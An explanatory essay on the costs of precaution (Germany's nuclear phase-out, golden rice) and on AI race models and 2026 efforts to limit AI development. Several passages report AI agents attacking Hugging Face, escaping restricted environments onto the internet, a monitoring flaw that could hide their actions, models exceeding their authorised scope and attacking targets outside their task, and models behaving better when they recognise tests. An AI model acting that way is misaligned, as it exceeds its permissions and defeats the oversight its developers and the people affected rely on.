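After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany immediately shut eight of its 17 reactors, and it closed the last three in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how much each German power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They used a machine-learning model trained on hourly records of how the plants responded to demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power.

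Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An early version of the study estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The published version estimates the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths. Germany has since burned much less coal, so the yearly cost has probably fallen. The country had planned a slower phase-out before Fukushima, so the accident mainly sped up the closures.

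Closing the reactors also removed the risk of an accident. To balance 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would have had to prevent about one accident every 50 years that killed 55,000 people. That death toll is close to the highest estimates for Chernobyl, where the reactor had a dangerous design that Germany never used. The phase-out is very hard to justify as a way of saving lives while coal replaces the reactors, though someone could still favour it because of nuclear waste or because an accident can make land uninhabitable.

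Officials can also be too cautious after an accident. The evacuation around Fukushima contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, mainly among old and sick people. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. Some evacuation was necessary because nobody knew at first how much radiation would escape, but many people stayed away long after the danger near their homes had become small.

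### Golden rice

In January 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced golden rice, which they had genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in places where poor families eat little except rice. In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow golden rice commercially. A Philippine court revoked the permit in April 2024, citing a lack of scientific certainty about safety.

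In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in approving Golden Rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. They assumed the rice had been available since the early 2000s and concluded that governments must have seen large costs in approving it.

The rice was not ready then. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that researchers at the company Syngenta replaced it in 2005 with one that had up to 23 times as much. Plant breeders then had to transfer the trait into local varieties, and in 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading candidate yielded less than ordinary rice. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that such problems explained the delay better than activists' opposition did. The institute applied for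 approval in the Philippines only in 2017, and official review there took about four years.

Potrykus has argued that regulation slows a crop long before anyone applies for approval. Each new genetic modification needs its own expensive safety tests, so developers have to choose one early and lose years if the resulting plants grow badly. Small public institutes also find the tests harder to afford than large companies do. This argument is strong, so four years is probably too low an estimate of the regulatory delay. But 20 years is too high, because the first version of the crop would have done little good even if governments had approved it at once.

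Wesseler and Zilberman's figure works out at 140,000 life years lost for each year of delay, so the loss was 560,000 life years if regulation caused four years of delay and 1.4 million if it caused ten. Both totals assume that farmers would have grown golden rice and that the children who needed it would have eaten it. Other remedies were available. In the Philippines, vitamin A deficiency among young children fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008 without golden rice.

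### Which failures foresight would have cured

Ignorance explains few of these failures. Midgley received warnings about leaded fuel before it went on sale. Ignorance better explains the harm from CFCs, which he helped to develop around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. No chemist then knew enough about the upper atmosphere to warn him that they could destroy ozone, and only earlier research could have prevented that mistake.

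Henderson and the Franck committee each foresaw harm but had no power to prevent it, and a more detailed forecast would not have given them any. They needed officials who were required to respond to their warnings or, in Henderson's case, a rule that kept leaded petrol off the market until someone had tested it properly.

The companies with power over leaded petrol profited from it and paid for most of the research. More foresight could have helped if someone else had done the research. Many health officials in 1925 said they would support a ban if they had proof of harm, and a few years of independent measurements in streets and in children's blood might have supplied it. AI companies similarly do much of the safety testing of their own models. Outside testers such as METR and AISI can correct for this only if they have enough access to find a danger and the company can't stop them from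 publishing it.

Foresight helps least when rivals can't trust each other. American and Soviet leaders understood very well what nuclear and biological weapons could do, and a more vivid forecast might have made each side build them faster. They lacked a way to check what the other side was doing, and governments still haven't agreed on one for biological weapons.

Harmful caution usually has a different cause. As Sunstein observed, people notice one risk and overlook another. German officials could easily have looked up how many people coal kills, but the victims of coal smoke, like those of a delayed cure, are hard to identify. Publicly comparing both risks before the decision would have helped more than a better forecast of either. Powerlessness also played a part in the case of golden rice, because the children who stood to gain had no say.

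### Counting what did not happen

Prevented disasters and forgone benefits are both hard to measure, because each is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under another policy, which nobody can observe. People with an interest in the answer can therefore choose convenient assumptions. A regulator may exaggerate the disaster it prevented, and a company may exaggerate the good its product would have done.

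Researchers can sometimes find a comparison that limits this freedom. American stock-car racing used leaded fuel until 2007, and the economists Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik compared deaths near race tracks with deaths elsewhere, before and after the switch to unleaded. They found a clear effect on deaths from heart disease, according to the Center for Global Development. The German study had thousands of hours of data from before and after the reactors closed. No such comparison is possible for golden rice, because hardly anyone has grown it.

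The largest disasters offer the fewest cases to compare, so it is hard to tell whether a precaution prevented one. Suppose the chance of nuclear war would have been 1 percent a year without arms control treaties, and the treaties halved it. The chance of 50 years without a nuclear war would be about 78 percent with the treaties (0.995^50) and about 61 percent without them (0.99^50). Those 50 years would be weak evidence that the treaties worked, because they are only about 1.3 times as likely if the treaties halved the risk as if they did nothing. Yet in this example the treaties would have prevented a great many expected deaths. Ten years without a disaster after a pause in AI development would be similarly weak evidence that the pause had prevented anything.

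## Whether AI developers and governments can keep to limits

An AI company may want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. If it stops, it gives up the chance to lead, and its rivals may still cause the catastrophe it feared. American and Soviet leaders faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 2026, several AI companies limited themselves anyway, and governments began to discuss limits, so there is now some evidence of how reliable such promises are.

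### Why rivals run risks they would rather avoid

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of thinking tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of finishing first. A catastrophe would harm every company, including any that had dropped out of the race.

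Some invented numbers show how this can trap them. Two companies compete for a prize worth 10, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 100. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both race and 8 percent if only one does. A company's average payoff is then:

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | −5.5 | +1.2 |
| Company stops | −8 | 0 |

If both companies race, for example, each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 10, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that makes the prize worthless and in which each company loses 100. Each company's expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. Even the winner's expected payoff is negative, at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Both companies race anyway, because each does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dziuda explains in an interview with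 UChicago Harris (2026) that companies that would suffer from a catastrophe anyway "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same resources are split among more companies, each company spends a larger share on speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. More computing power can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because companies spend some of it on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A government that taxes or restricts computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with only a few companies.

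Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large danger would not make everyone stop. If a company faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it races or waits, its expected loss from catastrophe is also the same, so the danger can't affect its choice. This assumes that one company's restraint doesn't change the risk. In the example above, restraint lowers the risk by two percentage points, so a company whose rival is racing would drop out if its loss from a catastrophe were greater than 225 (4.5/0.02).

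Tan's remedies are liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize. In the example, if the two companies split the prize whoever wins, a company whose rival races gets −3.4 by stopping and −5.5 by racing, so neither has a reason to race.

### How much faster a race might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three companies. It begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, racing companies take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on how much computing power each may devote to making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 percent. Gan chose the limit that is best for the companies themselves, without counting anyone else's losses, so even selfish companies would want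 a much slower pace if all of them had to keep to it.

The 18 months are an assumption, however. Gan asks how strong competition would have to be to produce such a fast race. At that speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A company that discounts its profits by 0.25 percent a month, and counts only a third of the hazard it adds because three companies share the loss, would accept 0.0075 of extra hazard to finish a month sooner. It would therefore slow down unless coming first were worth a great deal. The model could explain a fast race but doesn't predict one.

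If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Human behaviour may make restraint harder still. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A game is weak evidence of how a company's board would behave, but this one suggests that a leading company may make a rival reckless by pulling further ahead and calm it by letting it catch up.

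Companies may also find it easier to agree to stop if they try early. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose technology becomes dangerous once it is more advanced than the available safety measures. When the companies are equally advanced, both pause if they are only a little past that point, but race if they are far past it.

### What companies did in 2026

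In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The race models predict this kind of retreat, since the pledge applied to only one competitor. Outsiders also had no way to enforce the pledge.

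The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for government help because they wanted limits that would apply to every company. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He argues that slower gains in capability could provide a year or two for safety research and testing.

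Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to make the same commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Evaluators don't slow anyone down, but an agreement on pace would need people like them, because each company would want proof that the others were complying. The companies have not yet made such an agreement.

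OpenAI's two training pauses both came after something had gone wrong. In August, it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

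Those 11 days did produce some protection. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and reported one that could have let attackers run their own code. That flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use.

But outsiders could confirm only part of this. A separate review earlier in the year by METR and the safety group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI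 had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Two other decisions came earlier in a model's development. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic went further by postponing its next training run until at least January, since a shelved model still exists and its developer can keep using it internally. Both decisions suggest that a company will sometimes give up revenue to avoid a danger, but they don't show what it would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

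### Which limits bind

The US government's main response was the White House accord of 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised four layers of checks: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reads the audits and enforces repairs. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

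The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses these dates. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is already investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It might therefore act against a company that advertised controls it didn't have. The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

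Even a binding version of the accord would let companies race, because it sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if every company had to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power but could choose its own pace, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Under the common limit on capability research, it would be 4 percent.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Illinois has also passed a law that requires audits of frontier developers.

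The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two countries would use it to share good practices for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warning of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump said on the same trip that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

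| Limit | Legally binding | Who checks | Restricts the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own pauses | No | The company, with some outside review | Yes, while they last |
| White House accord | No | Company staff, a hired auditor and the board | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | European Commission | Not directly |
| Illinois law | Yes | Auditors | No |
| US–China dialogue | No | Nobody | No |

At the end of 2026, some limits on AI are binding, but only non-binding ones affect the pace of AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

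### Promising low risk and a short delay

Supporters of pacing often promise both to cap the danger at any time and to keep the delay short enough that a rival can't take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises.

Gan takes the AI Futures Project's example, in which development at full speed lasts 18 months. The project estimates that if the leading country halted, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. A regulator can therefore allow 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. For the cap, he uses a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each.

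Without any safety research, using the final model would by itself create a hazard of 2.82 a month. This is 57 times the cap of 0.0492, so safety research has to cut the hazard 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings.

In the scenario, a company that devotes its usual 5 percent of computing power to safety halves the hazard about every eight months. If it devotes all its computing power to safety, safety research gets 20 times as much but goes only 2.74 times as fast, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns and some learning doesn't depend on it. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months.

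The work takes 17.2 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, which fits within 30 months. If research is half as productive, the work takes 34.4 months, and the regulator has to break one of its promises. To finish within 30 months, research must be at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes. No schedule can lower this minimum, because the calculation already assumes that the company does nothing except safety research.

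A real company also has to build the model, so Gan considers a plan in which the company spends a year on safety alone and then does the development it would otherwise have done. The available computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research. The company can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75, but customers get nothing until the 30 months are over.

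All of these figures depend on judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the rival's year come from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from the project's guess that strict regulation would reduce the risk to 40 percent. The results change considerably under different judgments. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent and the cap stayed the same, the hazard would have to fall only about 12-fold, which would take 10.5 months and require a productivity of 0.35. If the rival needed only six months to catch up in the original example, the required productivity would be 0.72.

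Gan's formula is most useful for checking what a regulator can promise. A regulator who can't rule out low productivity shouldn't guarantee both a strict cap and a short delay, whatever the exact numbers are. Gan assumes that companies comply and that someone can measure the hazard. Inspectors would find it easier to check how much computing power a company uses for training, but even then they would struggle to distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more capable.

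### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Gan's regulator has to make its promises before it knows how well safety research works. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose a limit that changes as people learn. They distinguish learning by doing, which requires developing or using the technology on a larger scale, from learning by waiting, which requires only time.

If a million people use a new AI model for a month and none has a serious accident, a regulator can be about 95 percent confident that each user's monthly risk of one is below three in a million. But if the model slowly made people worse at their jobs, and the effect took two years to become visible, adding ten million users in the first month would not help the regulator detect it. Wider use can cause irreversible harm, but waiting delays the benefits.

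Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows. The company may always go slower than that, but not faster. Good news lets the limit rise sooner, and bad news can stop it from rising.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case guarantee. Society does at least as well as if the regulator had made every decision itself, whatever the company privately knows and however much it undervalues the harm to others. The proof assumes that the company favours the technology more than society does and knows at least as much as the regulator. If such a company still goes slower than the limit allows, it probably has a reason for caution that would worry the regulator too.

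Their other theorem is that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, an adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to abandon it later. Such a policy would be valuable to a government that expects heavy lobbying once a profitable model is ready.

The theorems assume a single company, a technology that is either good or bad, expansion that nobody can reverse, and a regulator that can observe the technology's level and enforce the limit perfectly. The assumption about reversal is too pessimistic for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, but about right for an open-weight one. The single-company assumption is a more serious problem, because the difficulty in 2026 was competition among companies and countries. An adaptive limit also can't guarantee a maximum delay, since bad news may keep arriving. It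 is a good way to set a common rule, but the theorems don't show how to get rivals to accept one.

### Would pacing help the wrong people?

Many American officials fear that pacing would help China. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, the danger would remain and the United States would have less influence over it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, which leaves room for a short pause but not an indefinite one. A leader that used its whole lead would have no margin if its estimate were wrong.

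Supporters can reply that a limited delay would use part of the US lead for safety work and still leave the United States ahead. The United States can protect its lead by guarding its models against theft and restricting exports of advanced chips, although it has allowed some sales to China under licence. This reply is reasonable for a delay of a few months, but it fails for the 69 months in Gan's common rule. A delay that long would require China to slow down too.

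Critics also suspect that leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting them use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also look much like a cartel.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer another explanation for why companies ask for regulation. A company in a race may sincerely want a common rule because it could then spend more on safety without falling behind. Both motives can be present, so it is better to judge the rule than the company. For example, requiring every developer to get a licence protects the leading companies, while a rule that applies only above a very large amount of computing power costs a small company nothing.

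Part of this objection is harder to answer, because if having fewer companies makes the race safer, the safest market may also be the one in which a few people have the most power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in a government project that puts safety first, since it could encourage private companies to be more careful. But it would also give a government control of very powerful AI, which would worry many people at least as much.

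Gan describes a different solution, in which every company publishes its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals and criminals could read whatever they published.

### What would show that pacing works

A limit has not really been tested until keeping it requires a large sacrifice. The best evidence that developers can keep to limits would be for a company to announce a threshold, reach it, and stop training before any harm occurred, even though a competitor was about to release a stronger system. If outside evaluators confirmed that training had stopped, other companies would have a reason to believe the next such promise.

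Anthropic's postponement may be an early test. If OpenAI and Google use the time to pull ahead and Anthropic resumes training in response, that would support the view that one company can't slow the race. If they also hold back, one company's restraint may influence others more than Gan's model implies. The accord's deadlines are an easier test, but a company could hire an auditor by 31 December and learn very little. A more informative test would be whether auditors publish serious faults and whether companies delay a model because of them.

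A slower pace also has to make AI safer, and testers could check this by running the same secret tests on each new model. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. In Gan's scenario, safety research at the usual level of effort halves the danger in about eight months, so after eight months of pacing, a similarly capable model should make such attacks in about 15 percent of runs. These attacks are only a rough guide to the risk of catastrophe, and a model might behave better just because it recognises the test. But if the rate were still near 29 percent, the developer would have given up eight months of its lead for very little protection.
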